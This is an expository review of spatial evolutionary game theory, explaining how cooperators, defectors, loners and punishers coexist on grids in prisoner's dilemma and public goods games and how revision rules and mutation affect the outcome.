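# Coexistence of cooperators, defectors, loners and punishers in spatial prisoner's dilemma games, and the effect of mutation

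## The game, the grid and the rules for changing strategy

Spatial prisoner's dilemma games are mathematical models of cooperation in which players occupy the cells of a grid, play a simple game against their neighbours, and occasionally change strategy. They belong to evolutionary game theory, which biologists, economists and physicists use to work out which behaviours spread in a population and which die out. Early models had two strategies, cooperating and defecting. Later ones added loners, who stay out of the game for a small fixed payoff, and punishers, who give up some of their own payoff to reduce that of defectors. Players may also switch strategy at random, which modellers call mutation. When all four strategies survive together, and how mutation affects them, depends on the payoffs, on who meets whom and, to a surprising degree, on how players revise their strategies.

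### The payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a defector pays nothing. If b = 3 and c = 1, a player whose partner cooperates earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. A player whose partner defects loses 1 by cooperating and earns 0 by defecting. Defecting earns 1 more either way, so two players who each look after their own payoff both defect and earn nothing, although they would have earned 2 each if both had cooperated.

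Many authors describe the same game with four letters: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. Here R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

On a grid a player has several neighbours and collects a payoff from each. With m neighbours, k of whom cooperate, a cooperator earns kb − mc and a defector earns kb. The gap is mc whatever the neighbours do. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, list the average payoff per neighbour for every possible neighbourhood of four, using the common textbook values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0:

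| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Defector earns | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Within each column, the defector earns more than the cooperator. But a cooperator can earn more than a defector in a different column. For example, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 3, while a defector with only one earns 2. The revision rule determines whether such comparisons between players in different surroundings matter.

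Much of the evidence on loners and punishers comes from a related game for groups, the public goods game. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, Hauert and Szabó (2003) give an example in which four players have $10 each and may put money into a pool that the experimenter doubles and splits equally. If all four invest everything, each ends with $20. But an invested dollar returns only 50 cents to the investor, so a player who keeps the $10 while the other three invest everything ends with $25, and each investor ends with $15.

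In general, N players share a pool, each cooperator contributes one unit, and the experimenter multiplies the contributions by r. With n cooperators in the group, a defector earns rn/N and a cooperator earns rn/N − 1. Hauert and Szabó show that this is a prisoner's dilemma played against each of the other N − 1 members, with

b = r/N and c = (N − r) / (N(N − 1)).

For the $10 example, with N = 4 and r = 2, the formula gives a benefit of $5 and a cost of about $1.67 per partner. Three cooperating partners bring in $15 and the player's own cooperation costs $5, so the net gain is $10, as expected. The condition b > c becomes r > 1, and cooperating has a cost only if r < N. When r is greater than N, a contributor gets back more than they put in, so the dilemma weakens.

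A loner takes a fixed payoff σ instead of playing. Hauert and Szabó place it above what a group of defectors earns and below what a group of cooperators earns, so 0 < σ < r − 1 in the public goods game and 0 < σ < b − c in the prisoner's dilemma. With b = 3, c = 1 and σ = 1, staying out is the best reply to a defector and the worst reply to a cooperator. This ordering produces cyclic dominance, a rock-paper-scissors relation among cooperators, defectors and loners. In the public goods game, loners also change the size of the group because only those who take part share the pool, so the simple conversion between the two games no longer holds with a fixed N.

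A punisher pays an amount γ for each defector it meets, and the defector loses a fine β. This leaves open whether the punisher also cooperates, and authors have answered differently. *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (2010) treats punishing cooperators and punishing defectors as separate strategies. Kim and Lee (2016), in *Behavior of Self-Motivated Agents in Complex Networks*, whose model puts exactly the four strategies on a grid, use a punisher that only punishes. They took the idea from a 2009 model by Traulsen and colleagues and removed the contribution. With b = 3, c = 1, β = 2 and γ = 0.5 the two punishers compare as follows:

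| Meeting | Punisher contributes | Punisher does not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher and cooperator | 2 and 2 | 3 and −1 |
| Punisher and defector | −1.5 and 1 | −0.5 and −2 |
| Two punishers | 2 each | 0 each |

The fine has the same effect in both columns, since cooperating against either punisher yields a higher payoff than defecting when β exceeds c. Otherwise the two punishing strategies differ, so a result about one does not automatically apply to the other. Punishers who contribute can do well together, but they are vulnerable to second-order free riders, cooperators who benefit from the fines without giving up any payoff to impose them. Punishers who do not contribute exploit cooperators just as defectors do, and a group made up only of such punishers earns nothing.

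### The grid

Each cell of the grid holds one player, who stays there. The two standard neighbourhoods are the von Neumann neighbourhood, which consists of the four cells that share a side with the player's own, and the Moore neighbourhood, which adds the four diagonal cells. A public goods group on the grid usually consists of a player and all its neighbours, so the group size N is 5 or 9.

On a flat board, cells at the border have fewer neighbours than the others; with the Moore neighbourhood, a corner cell has only three. Most authors avoid this by joining the left edge to the right and the top to the bottom, which forms a torus where every cell has the same number of neighbours. Kim and Lee, for example, describe a torus of 50 by 50 cells with 2,500 players.

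The natural comparison is a well-mixed population, in which anyone may meet anyone. There the two-strategy prisoner's dilemma ends with defectors only. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that a grid can change this. Nowak and Sigmund (1999), in *Games on Grids*, review their model, and *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter of an online textbook on agent-based models, rebuilds it step by step. Every player plays once against each of the eight Moore neighbours and once against itself. Then all players at the same moment take over the strategy of whoever scored highest among the neighbours and themselves. Nowak and May set R = 1 and S = P = 0, which leaves the temptation T as the only number to vary. (With S equal to P the game lies on the border of the prisoner's dilemma, since cooperating against a defector costs nothing extra.)

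A 2 × 2 block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, with T = 1.85, shows why cooperators can survive. Each cooperator plays the three others and itself, and earns 4. The highest-scoring defectors each touch two cooperators and earn 2 × 1.85 = 3.7. Each of the twelve defectors touching the block therefore has a cooperator as its highest-scoring neighbour and switches to cooperation, so the block grows to 4 × 4.

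Defectors can spread too. When T = 1.85, a defector at the corner of a 3 × 3 block in a sea of cooperators touches five cooperators and earns 9.25, slightly more than the 9 earned by a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate. The small block of cooperators grows if 4 > 2T (T < 2), and the block of defectors grows at its corners if 5T > 9 (T > 1.8). Each side can therefore invade the other when T is between 1.8 and 2. In this range, Nowak and May found that clusters keep growing, colliding and breaking up, while the share of cooperators stays close to 0.318 from most starting positions.

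The effect has limits, as the benefit and cost version of the game shows. Suppose cooperators fill one half of a large Moore grid and defectors the other, and nobody plays against themselves. A cooperator at the front has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5b − 8c. A defector at the front has three and earns 3b, so the cooperators advance only if b > 4c. At b = 5 and c = 1, they advance because the cooperator earns 17 and the defector 15. At b = 3 and c = 1, the cooperator earns 7 and the defector 9, so the cooperators don't advance. The defectors don't advance either, because the cooperator at the front copies a cooperating neighbour further inside, who earns 16.

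In *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, Hauert (2002) ran simulations over a wide range of payoffs and found that cooperation persists on the Moore grid roughly where this growth condition holds. The textbook payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not meet the condition, and Hauert reports that defectors then take over the whole grid. Hauert also found that the slightest random disturbance removes clusters that hold their ground without growing, which matters for any model with mutation.

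Cooperators find it harder to survive when players have more neighbours, because each player at the edge of a cluster is exposed to more defectors. In the public goods game without loners, Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators survived when r was above about 2.4 in von Neumann groups of five and above about 3.27 in Moore groups of nine. Both values are well below the group size N, so players still faced the dilemma.

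### Copying a neighbour or choosing the best reply

Nowak and May's players imitate. Imitation comes in several forms, and Hauert compares three of them:

- a player copies the highest scorer in the neighbourhood;
- a player copies a neighbour who did better, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff;
- a player copies anyone in the neighbourhood, itself included, with a probability proportional to that player's score, and so occasionally copies someone who did worse.

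The more random the rule for changing strategy, the closer Hauert's results came to those of a well-mixed population. The standing front at b = 3 shows how this can happen. A cooperator at the front who always copies the top scorer will copy a cooperator from the interior and so keep cooperating, but one who may copy any better-earning neighbour will eventually copy the defector across the front.

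Under best response, by contrast, a revising player looks at what the neighbours are doing now, calculates what each available strategy would earn against them, and takes the best. Szabó and Fáth point out in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that this demands more of players, who must know every possible strategy as well as what their neighbours are doing. The rule is also short-sighted, since the player assumes the neighbours will keep their current strategies.

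Under best response, clusters no longer protect cooperators in the two-strategy game. Players compare only what they would earn themselves from each strategy, not how cooperators and defectors elsewhere are doing. With b = 5 and c = 1, a cooperator on the advancing front earns 17 and would earn 25 by defecting, while one deep inside the cluster earns 32 and would earn 40. Every cooperator who revises therefore defects. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, confirmed this with simulations in which lattices, random networks and several other kinds of network all failed to promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma under best response.

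Best response is not always bad for cooperation, because extra strategies change the payoffs that each player compares. If n of a player's eight neighbours are punishers and all eight take part in the game, defecting saves 8c but brings fines of nβ, so cooperating earns more than defecting when nβ > 8c. It may still earn less than staying out or punishing. *Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma* (2023) gives an example with one added strategy, in which the grid harmed cooperation when players imitated, and best response undid the harm.

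The rules also differ in whether they can bring back a strategy that has died out. An imitator can copy only a strategy that some neighbour uses, so under imitation a lost strategy never returns. A player who chooses the best reply can adopt a strategy that nobody on the grid is using, which is why Roca and colleagues call best response an innovative rule. The survival of four strategies is therefore much less remarkable under best response than under imitation, where a single run of bad luck can eliminate one of them permanently.

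### Who revises when

In Nowak and May's model, all players update their strategies at the same time. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected in 1993 that this requires a global clock, which few real populations have. When they updated one randomly chosen cell at a time, defectors took over the grid. According to Nowak and Sigmund, later simulations showed that this happens only for a limited range of payoffs, and that cooperators persist under both kinds of timing over substantial ranges. With a probabilistic imitation rule, cooperators persisted at more values of T when cells updated one at a time. Hauert also found surprisingly little difference between the two kinds of timing, while randomness in the imitation rule had a much larger effect.

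With best response, simultaneous revision can make the whole population alternate between cooperation and defection forever. In the snowdrift game, for example, a player does best by doing the opposite of its opponent, so if everybody defects, everybody switches to cooperation at the next step and back to defection at the one after. Modellers prevent this by letting each player revise only with some probability p, the revision probability, at each step. Roca and colleagues used p = 0.1, and got virtually the same results with p = 0.01 and with one player revising at a time. In their two-strategy games, p affected little besides the speed of change. Kim and Lee, who call p the participation rate, report that with four strategies and mutation it also affects the outcome.

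### Two ways to add mutation

Mutation means that a player switches to a random strategy regardless of payoff. The mutation rate μ is the probability that this happens in a given step. Mutation represents genetic mutation in biological models and people trying something new in social models, which is why some authors call μ the exploration rate.

Mutation can either replace a strategy revision or follow it. In one exercise in *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, based on 1996 work by Mukherji and colleagues, a player has a small probability of choosing at random, with equal chances, between cooperating and defecting, and otherwise follows Nowak and May's rule. Half of these random choices leave the player's strategy unchanged. Other models require a mutant to take a different strategy, so the same value of μ can produce different amounts of change. In another exercise from the same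 work, players first follow the rule, and then each cooperator has a small chance of becoming a defector. Kim and Lee also apply mutation after revision, but to all four strategies, and any player can mutate, including those who did not revise in that step.

Whether mutation replaces revision or is added to it matters a great deal when p is small. If mutation replaces revision, a fraction μ of revision opportunities ends in a random choice whatever the value of p, so lowering p only slows everything down. If mutation is added, each player revises p times per step on average and mutates μ times, so the ratio of random to deliberate choices is μ/p. With μ = 0.1, there is one mutation for every ten revisions when p = 1. When p = 0.01, there are ten mutations for every revision, and the population is close to a random mixture whatever the payoffs are.

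Mutation also differs from noisy choice. Szabó and Fáth describe a smoothed best response in which the probability of choosing a strategy rises exponentially with its payoff divided by a noise level K. When K is low, a player rarely chooses a strategy with a payoff far below the best, but still often chooses one with a payoff only slightly below it. A mutating player makes large and small mistakes equally often.

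### When a population has settled

A population is in a stationary state when the shares of the strategies no longer drift, even if single cells keep changing. In Nowak and May's model, for example, the share of cooperators holds steady at about 0.318 while the clusters keep changing. Schweitzer and colleagues found a more static pattern on a grid of 40 by 40 cells with von Neumann neighbourhoods. From an even random mixture, cooperators first shrank to a few islands, then spread until they were the majority, and the pattern settled except for very small periodic changes.

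Such cases can look alike on a graph of the strategy shares. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (Aydogmus, 2026) therefore compares two copies of the same grid that differ in a few cells and counts how many cells differ later. When all cells copy their best neighbour at the same time, the difference dies out for some payoffs and persists indefinitely for others. For some payoffs, a tiny difference dies out but a larger one keeps the grid permanently disordered.

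In a frozen state, no cell changes. Under best response, every player is already playing a best reply to its neighbours, so the state is a Nash equilibrium. Several strategies can coexist in a frozen state, each kept stable by the others. With any mutation rate above zero, no state stays frozen forever, because some player will eventually switch and may give its neighbours a reason to switch too.

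An absorbing state is one that the population cannot leave without mutation. Which states are absorbing depends on the revision rule. A grid of cooperators is absorbing under imitation, since there is no other strategy to copy, but under best response the first player to revise their strategy will defect. A grid of defectors is absorbing under both rules if cooperation and defection are the only strategies. If players can also stay out as loners, the grid of defectors is still absorbing under imitation but not under best response, because a loner's payoff σ is higher than the zero that defectors earn from one another.

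## Loners and the cycle that keeps three strategies alive

A loner among defectors earns more than they do, so players who imitate higher earners will copy it. The option of staying out can therefore free a population from general defection. John Batali and Philip Kitcher added this option to the prisoner's dilemma in 1995. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, trace the idea back to Rousseau, who described a hunting party whose members could drop out and collect mushrooms. A mushroom picker gives up a share of the hunt's larger reward but doesn't risk going hungry because of an unreliable partner.

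### How each strategy replaces another

Much of the work on loners in pairwise games builds on a model that Szabó and Hauert (2002) introduced in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*. The table shows what the player on the left earns in one meeting:

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against a loner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | 0 | σ |
| Defector | b | 0 | σ |
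| Loner | σ | σ | σ |

Here b is the temptation to defect, Nowak and May's T, and lies between 1 and 2. A loner's partner also receives σ, because no game takes place. Each player adds up the payoffs from four neighbours. A randomly chosen player x then picks a random neighbour y and copies it with probability

W = 1 / (1 + exp[(m_x − m_y)/K]),

where m_x and m_y are the two players' total payoffs and K is the amount of noise. Szabó and Hauert set K = 0.1 and σ = 0.3. With this much noise, a player copies an equally successful neighbour half the time, a neighbour who is ahead by 0.5 about 99.3% of the time, and one who is behind by 0.5 about 0.7% of the time.

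A loner earns 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 whatever its neighbours do. When b = 1.5, a single defector among cooperators earns 6, while each cooperator next to it earns 3, so those cooperators copy it.

Along a straight front between the two strategies, however, a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector opposite has one and earns 1.5. But players revise one at a time, which makes the front ragged. When one defector at the front switches to cooperation, the defectors on either side of it touch two cooperators each and earn 3. The cooperators they face also earn 3, and now copy them half the time when they compare payoffs. A cooperator who switches to defection this way still touches three cooperators and earns 4.5. So cooperators tend to expand along straight boundaries and lose ground along irregular ones.

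Behind the front, defectors have no cooperators left to exploit. A defector with three defecting neighbours and one loner earns 0.3, and will almost certainly copy the loner if it compares itself with it. A defector with a cooperating neighbour earns at least 1.5, which is more than the loner's 1.2. Loners therefore spread mainly where defectors have no cooperating neighbours.

The last step, from loners back to cooperators, needs two cooperators side by side. A single cooperator among loners earns 1.2, the same as they do, so it is as likely to become a loner as to be joined by a second cooperator. But two adjacent cooperators each earn 1 from the other and 0.3 from each of their three other neighbours, for a total of 1.9. A loner that compares itself with one of them copies it more than 99.9% of the time. Cooperation then spreads until a defector reaches the cooperators and the cycle starts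 again.

Szabó and Vukov (2004) explain in *Cooperation for volunteering and partially random partnerships* that this cycle arises at the boundaries between domains, which are areas where neighbours share a strategy. Loners replace defectors because defectors earn so little from one another, and cooperators replace loners because cooperators earn so much from one another. The payoffs from a single meeting would not produce the cycle, since a loner and its partner earn the same. Loners therefore have no direct advantage over defectors, and cooperators have none over loners.

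In the public goods game, loners also help restore cooperation by reducing the number of players who share the pool. EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, a web page on Hauert's research, explains that cooperation temporarily becomes the better choice when the number of participants falls below r. If r = 3 and all nine members of a group take part, each contributed unit returns a third of a unit to its contributor. If seven members stay out, it returns 1.5 units.

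### Well-mixed pairs end as loners

A two-player game cannot shrink in this way, and the cycle stops without a grid. Let x be the share of cooperators among the players who take part. Defectors earn more than cooperators from any mixture of partners, so x keeps falling. When two participants meet, a defector earns xb on average and a cooperator earns x, while a loner always gets σ. Once x is below σ/b, which is 0.2 in the example, loners earn more than both and take over. Szabó and Hauert found that a well-mixed population ended with only loners, whatever the initial mixture or parameters.

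In larger groups, however, the shares of the three strategies oscillate in a well-mixed public goods game when r is greater than 2, according to the review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014), which also reports similar cycles in laboratory experiments.

### Three strategies on a grid

Cooperators, defectors and loners can coexist indefinitely on a grid, whereas loners take over when players interact in pairs in a well-mixed population. Szabó and Hauert used square grids with 400 cells a side, and up to 800 near the values of b at which a strategy dies out. They started from random mixtures, let the population settle, and then averaged each strategy's share over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. In each step, a player had on average one chance to revise its strategy.

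All three strategies survived when b was above 1.026. Below that value the loners died out, because clustering was enough to protect the cooperators and there were too few defectors for the loners to replace. Without loners, cooperators on this kind of grid disappear once b passes a threshold. That threshold depends on the noise and, according to Szabó and Fáth, never exceeds about 1.1. With loners, cooperators survive at any b up to 2.

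Like Nowak and May's game, this one lies on the border of the prisoner's dilemma. Szabó and Vukov therefore gave a cooperator a payoff of −0.1 for meeting a defector, which makes the game a true prisoner's dilemma. The three strategies still coexisted on the grid.

Surprisingly, defectors become rarer and loners more common as the temptation to defect, b, rises. With a higher b, defectors replace cooperators more quickly. This leaves fewer cooperators to replace loners, so loners increase and replace more defectors. In a rock-paper-scissors relation, helping one strategy therefore benefits the strategy that replaces it.

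Taking part on this grid also earns players more than opting out. Szabó and Hauert found that cooperators earned considerably more than defectors on average, and that the population as a whole earned more than the loner's payoff, though far less than if everybody had cooperated.

### Why the grid prevents large oscillations

Each cell on the grid keeps cycling from cooperator to defector to loner and back, but the shares of the three strategies in the whole population stay nearly constant. A strategy can only spread from one cell to the next, so distant regions have little influence on each other and reach each stage at different times. Cooperators are returning to one region while defectors are taking over another. Canova and Arenzon (2017), in *Risk and interaction aversion*, show that from a random start the shares swing widely at first, and the swings die down as the regions get out of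 step.

To test the importance of distance, Szabó and Hauert also ran the game on random regular graphs. Here too every player has four fixed partners, but they can be anywhere in the population. The result depended on b:

- between 1.039 and 1.485, all three strategies coexisted with steady shares;
- between 1.485 and about 1.82, the shares oscillated regularly, and the swings were larger at higher values of b;
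- above about 1.82, the swings grew until one of the strategies died out.

If the cooperators die out first, loners replace the defectors, and if the loners die out first, defectors replace the cooperators. At b = 1.8, close to the upper threshold, about 87% of runs with a million players ended with only loners and about 13% with only defectors.

Random links have this effect because they connect distant regions and synchronize them. When most players become loners at the same time, cooperators are scarce everywhere and cannot spread back from another region. Szabó and Vukov replaced 3% of the links on the grid with permanent random ones, and at b = 1.5 the whole population began to oscillate with a period of about 50 steps. Temporary random partners had an even stronger effect. Oscillations appeared when a player had about a 1.1% chance of meeting a random partner in place of a given neighbour,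 and above 2.1% they grew until a strategy died out. *Spatial prisoner's dilemma game with volunteering in Newman-Watts small-world networks* also reports collective oscillations when long-range links are added to a grid without removing any of the original ones.

Each player has four partners on both the grid and the random graph, so the number of partners cannot explain the difference. A common approximation tracks only how often each pair of strategies occurs on neighbouring cells, so it gives the same result for both. It predicts oscillations above b = 1.467, close to the threshold in the random graph simulations, but oscillations never appear on the grid.

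Without loners, random links can help cooperators. Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with K = 0.1 did better on random regular graphs than on square grids. With loners, both the cooperators and the population as a whole earn less on the random graph. The grid and the random graph also differ when the third strategy is tit-for-tat, which repeats the partner's last move. *Phase diagrams for three-strategy evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on regular graphs* (2009) describes the same steady coexistence on a square grid in that case.

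The cycle also needs a large grid to last. A small grid has few regions out of step with each other, so a chance fluctuation can remove a strategy permanently. Szabó and Vukov therefore simulated about a million players. Grid size matters less in Kim and Lee's model, which uses a much smaller grid and where players choose best replies.

### Public goods groups with loners

In larger groups, loners lower the value of r at which cooperation can survive. Hauert and Szabó compared games with and without loners for σ = 0.8. Players copied better-scoring neighbours with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. The table gives the approximate values of r at which the outcome changed:

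| | Von Neumann, groups of 5 | Moore, groups of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators survive without loners above | 2.4 | 3.265 |
| Cooperators survive with loners above | 1.8 | 2.03 |
| Loners die out above | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Defectors die out above | 3.1 | 4.725 |

With the Moore neighbourhood, all three strategies coexist when r is between 2.03 and 3.7. Only loners remain when r is below 2.03. Above 3.7, the outcome is the same as in the game without loners, where cooperators and defectors coexist up to r = 4.725 and only cooperators are left beyond that.

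Loners lower the threshold for cooperation by 0.6 in groups of five and by about 1.24 in groups of nine. Larger groups make cooperation harder, but loners remove most of this disadvantage. The thresholds for the two group sizes are 0.87 apart without loners and 0.23 apart with them. According to Hauert and Szabó, loners help in two ways: they occupy cells at the edge of a cooperating cluster that defectors would otherwise occupy, and they make the groups smaller, sometimes small enough for contributing to be worthwhile.

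In the von Neumann case, the threshold of 1.8 is the lowest possible, because below r = 1 + σ players earn less than they would by staying out, even when everyone cooperates.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on how players copy. Szabó and Hauert (2002), in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, studied the same groups of five with the noisy copying rule, K = 0.1, a cost of 0.1 for changing strategy and a loner payoff of 1. Without loners, cooperators needed an r above 4.526, almost the size of the group. With loners, all three strategies coexisted between r = 2 and r = 4.6005. Loners lowered the threshold by about 2.5, four times as much as in the other model. Most of the difference comes from the threshold without loners, which was only 2.4 in the other model, although the grid and the groups were the same.

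Near r = 2, the coexistence is fragile. Cooperators and loners are about equally common and occupy large domains, while a few small islands of defectors move through the cooperators' domains. If the defectors die out by chance, cooperators replace all the loners and the cycle ends. To avoid this, Szabó and Hauert used grids with up to 2,000 cells a side and carefully prepared the starting patterns.

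### When everyone would earn more by staying out

Coexistence doesn't always make a population better off. Hauert and Szabó also let players on the square grid meet one randomly chosen Moore neighbour at a time, again with σ = 0.8. All three strategies coexisted when r was between 1.8 and about 1.87, but players earned less on average than the 0.8 they would have earned if everyone had been a loner.

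The payoffs at r = 1.82 show why. Two cooperators earn 0.82 each, only 0.02 more than the 0.8 a loner earns. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns −0.09 and the defector 0.91. Their average of 0.41 is 0.39 less than a loner's payoff, so it takes almost twenty meetings between cooperators to make up for one meeting between a cooperator and a defector. Two defectors earn nothing. Players still give up the loner strategy because they compare individual payoffs, and cooperators and defectors both earn more than 0.8 when they meet a cooperator. Once r is high enough for loners to die out, the average payoff soon rises above 0.8.

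In the voluntary prisoner's dilemma with σ = 0.3, mutual cooperation yields a payoff more than three times that of staying out, so cooperators can tolerate some exploitation. The public goods games with larger groups are an intermediate case. Their average payoff stays close to σ while all three strategies coexist, so players do little better than if they all stayed out, but much better than if they had to take part.

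A high loner payoff, σ, can drive out cooperators who would have survived without loners. In the pairwise game, cooperators survive compulsory participation when r is above 1.735. With σ at 0.8, only loners survive until r reaches 1.8. Hauert and Szabó conclude that loners extend the range of cooperation in this game only if σ is below about 0.735.

### Other copying rules and empty cells

The coexistence does not depend on players revising their strategies one at a time. Canova and Arenzon repeated the voluntary prisoner's dilemma with all players revising at once. Loners died out below b = 1.013 instead of 1.026, and the other results hardly changed.

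Copying the highest-scoring neighbour produces a different kind of coexistence. *Simulation of an Optional Strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Cardinot, Gibbons and colleagues, 2016) used this rule on a 100 by 100 Moore grid with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two adjacent cooperators were again enough to take over a population of loners. When all three strategies started in equal numbers and the loner payoff was between 1.1 and 2, loners dominated, but in about half the runs clusters of at least nine cooperators survived among them, each cluster surrounded by defectors.

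These clusters need nine cells because a 3 × 3 block is the smallest with a cooperator whose eight neighbours all cooperate. That cooperator earns 24. A defector at the side of the block touches at most three cooperators and earns 20 if its other neighbours are defectors. The cooperators at the edge therefore copy the one in the middle and keep cooperating. The defectors next to the block earn more than both the cooperators they touch and the loners outside, so they keep defecting. They also separate the cooperators from the loners, whom the cooperators would otherwise replace.

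Here the cycle has stopped, except that some defectors alternate between defecting and staying out at certain loner payoffs. At payoffs between 1.7 and 1.9, small groups of cooperators and defectors also travel across the grid. Unlike in the noisy model, the result depends on the starting layout. For example, when the loner payoff was above 1, cooperators took over the whole grid if they started in a block surrounded by loners, with defectors beyond the loners. When the starting positions of the loners and defectors were swapped, the three strategies formed a stable pattern.

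When Canova and Arenzon left 35% of the cells permanently empty, loners died out at values of b up to about 1.5, even though defectors were often plentiful. The empty cells almost stopped the fronts between cooperators and defectors from moving, and confined defectors to small, separate pockets where loners could not last. When players could move into empty cells, all three strategies coexisted again.

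### Commitments and a fourth strategy

Song and Han's *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) combines the option of staying out with joint commitment. Players first decide whether to accept a commitment, which has a cost, and then cooperate, defect or leave. The 100 players meet and imitate one another in a well-mixed population, not on a grid. The freedom to leave made players more willing to commit, but most of them then left, and cooperation fell almost to zero when commitment had even a small cost. This agrees with the earlier result that players in well-mixed pairwise games end up as loners.

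When an institution rewarded only players who committed and then cooperated, a reward of about 0.75 was enough to turn a population of mostly defectors into one of mostly cooperators. Song and Han also tried rewarding everyone who committed and did not defect. Some players then committed, left the game and collected the reward, which reduced cooperation. The population could still earn more under this rule if the payoff for leaving was high.

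Loners may help even without a complete grid. *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (2025) presents an optional public goods game with two groups, in which group-level imitation can make the outcome more stable.

In *A novel route to cyclic dominance in voluntary social dilemmas*, Guo, Song and colleagues (2020) tested whether a fourth strategy can join the cycle on a grid. They added hedgers, who lose α from their payoff to learn what their partner will do and then do the same. The grid, noise and loner payoff were the same as in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma, except that some grids were larger, with up to 1,500 cells a side.

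Hedgers can take the loners' place in the cycle. Cooperators replace hedgers because they get the same benefits without α, the amount deducted from a hedger's payoff. Hedgers replace defectors because they cooperate with each other and give defectors nothing. Loners died out when α was small, and hedgers died out when it was large, so the original cycle returned. At α = 0.22, loners survived at low b and hedgers at high b.

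To confirm that these were true cycles, Guo and colleagues counted how often each strategy replaced another. When three strategies remained, defectors replaced cooperators, cooperators replaced the third strategy, and the third strategy replaced defectors, all at the same rate. These rates must be equal for each strategy's share to stay constant.

All four strategies coexisted only in a narrow range of hedging costs and temptations. There, hedgers slowly replaced loners, but loners survived because they took more cells from defectors than they lost to hedgers.

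## Punishers and the protection that a grid gives them

Loners limit defection by replacing defectors who have nobody left to exploit. Punishers reduce defectors' payoffs directly by fining them, but each fine also lowers the punisher's own payoff, and cooperators share the benefit without this loss. This drives punishers out of a well-mixed population, but on a grid they can outlast both cooperators and defectors.

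### The second-order free-rider problem

Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, simulated a public goods game with cooperators, defectors, punishers who contribute, and punishing defectors, who contribute nothing but fine other defectors. Players form groups of five. Each punisher takes β/4 from every defector in the group and pays γ/4 for doing so. In a group with n_C cooperators, n_P punishers and n_D ordinary defectors, the payoffs are:

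- cooperator: r(n_C + n_P)/5 − 1
- punisher: r(n_C + n_P)/5 − 1 − γn_D/4
- defector: r(n_C + n_P)/5 − βn_P/4

Suppose a group has one cooperator, two punishers and two defectors, with r = 3.5, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2. Everyone receives 2.1 from the pool. After contributions, costs and fines, the cooperator has 1.1, each punisher 1.0 and each defector 1.9.

A higher fine lowers the defectors' payoff but does not close the gap between punishers and cooperators. With β = 3, each defector earns only 0.6, but the cooperator still earns 0.1 more than the punishers. Cooperators earn more than punishers in any group that contains a defector, and the same in any other group. This is the second-order free-rider problem. When any player can meet any other, cooperators replace punishers, fines become rarer, and defectors then replace the cooperators.

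### How clusters protect punishers

Helbing and colleagues placed players on a von Neumann grid, where each player belongs to five overlapping groups, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours. Players add up their payoffs from all five groups and use the same noisy copying rule as in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma, with K = 0.5.

On the grid, the cost of punishing depends on who is nearby. A lone defector surrounded by punishers loses 5β in total, while a punisher next to it loses only γ/2, because twelve punishers share the cost. A lone punisher among defectors loses 5γ, while each defector next to it loses only β/2. Punishers therefore do badly when scattered and much better in clusters.

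For example, suppose r = 3.5, β = 0.7 and γ = 0.2. A lone defector among cooperators earns 14 and each cooperator next to it earns 11.1, so the cooperators tend to copy the defector. A lone defector among punishers earns 10.5 and each punisher next to it earns 11. When the defector compares itself with one of these neighbours, it becomes a punisher about 73% of the time.

Cooperators would still do better than punishers in the same position, but the two strategies soon separate. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Punish, but not too hard*, followed this process in a simpler model with only cooperators, defectors and punishers. From a random start, defectors spread almost everywhere and leave small islands of contributors, some containing both cooperators and punishers. Inside an island there are no defectors to punish, so cooperators and punishers earn the same and copy each other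 at random. Because the islands are small, chance soon leaves most of them with only one of the two strategies.

From then on, cooperators and punishers each compete with the defectors separately. Defectors take cells from the cooperators and punishers take cells from the defectors, so punishers replace cooperators without much direct contact between the two. The cooperators lose because they cannot fine the defectors that border them.

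In a run of the four-strategy model with r = 4.4 and β = γ = 0.1, defectors were the most common strategy after 10 steps and cooperators after 100. By step 500, defectors separated the clusters of cooperators from those of punishers. By step 2,000, the cooperators had died out and punishers were a large majority, with a few defectors remaining.

### Which strategies remain

At r = 3.5, contributors cannot survive on this grid without punishment, since cooperators need an r above about 3.74 to coexist with defectors. With all four strategies present at the start and no mutation, the outcome depends on the fine and the cost as follows:

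| Fine and cost at r = 3.5 | Strategies that remain |
|---|---|
| Fine too low for the cost | Defectors |
| Intermediate fine, moderate cost | Defectors and punishers |
| High fine | Punishers |
| Very low cost, fine around 0.12 | Punishers and punishing defectors |

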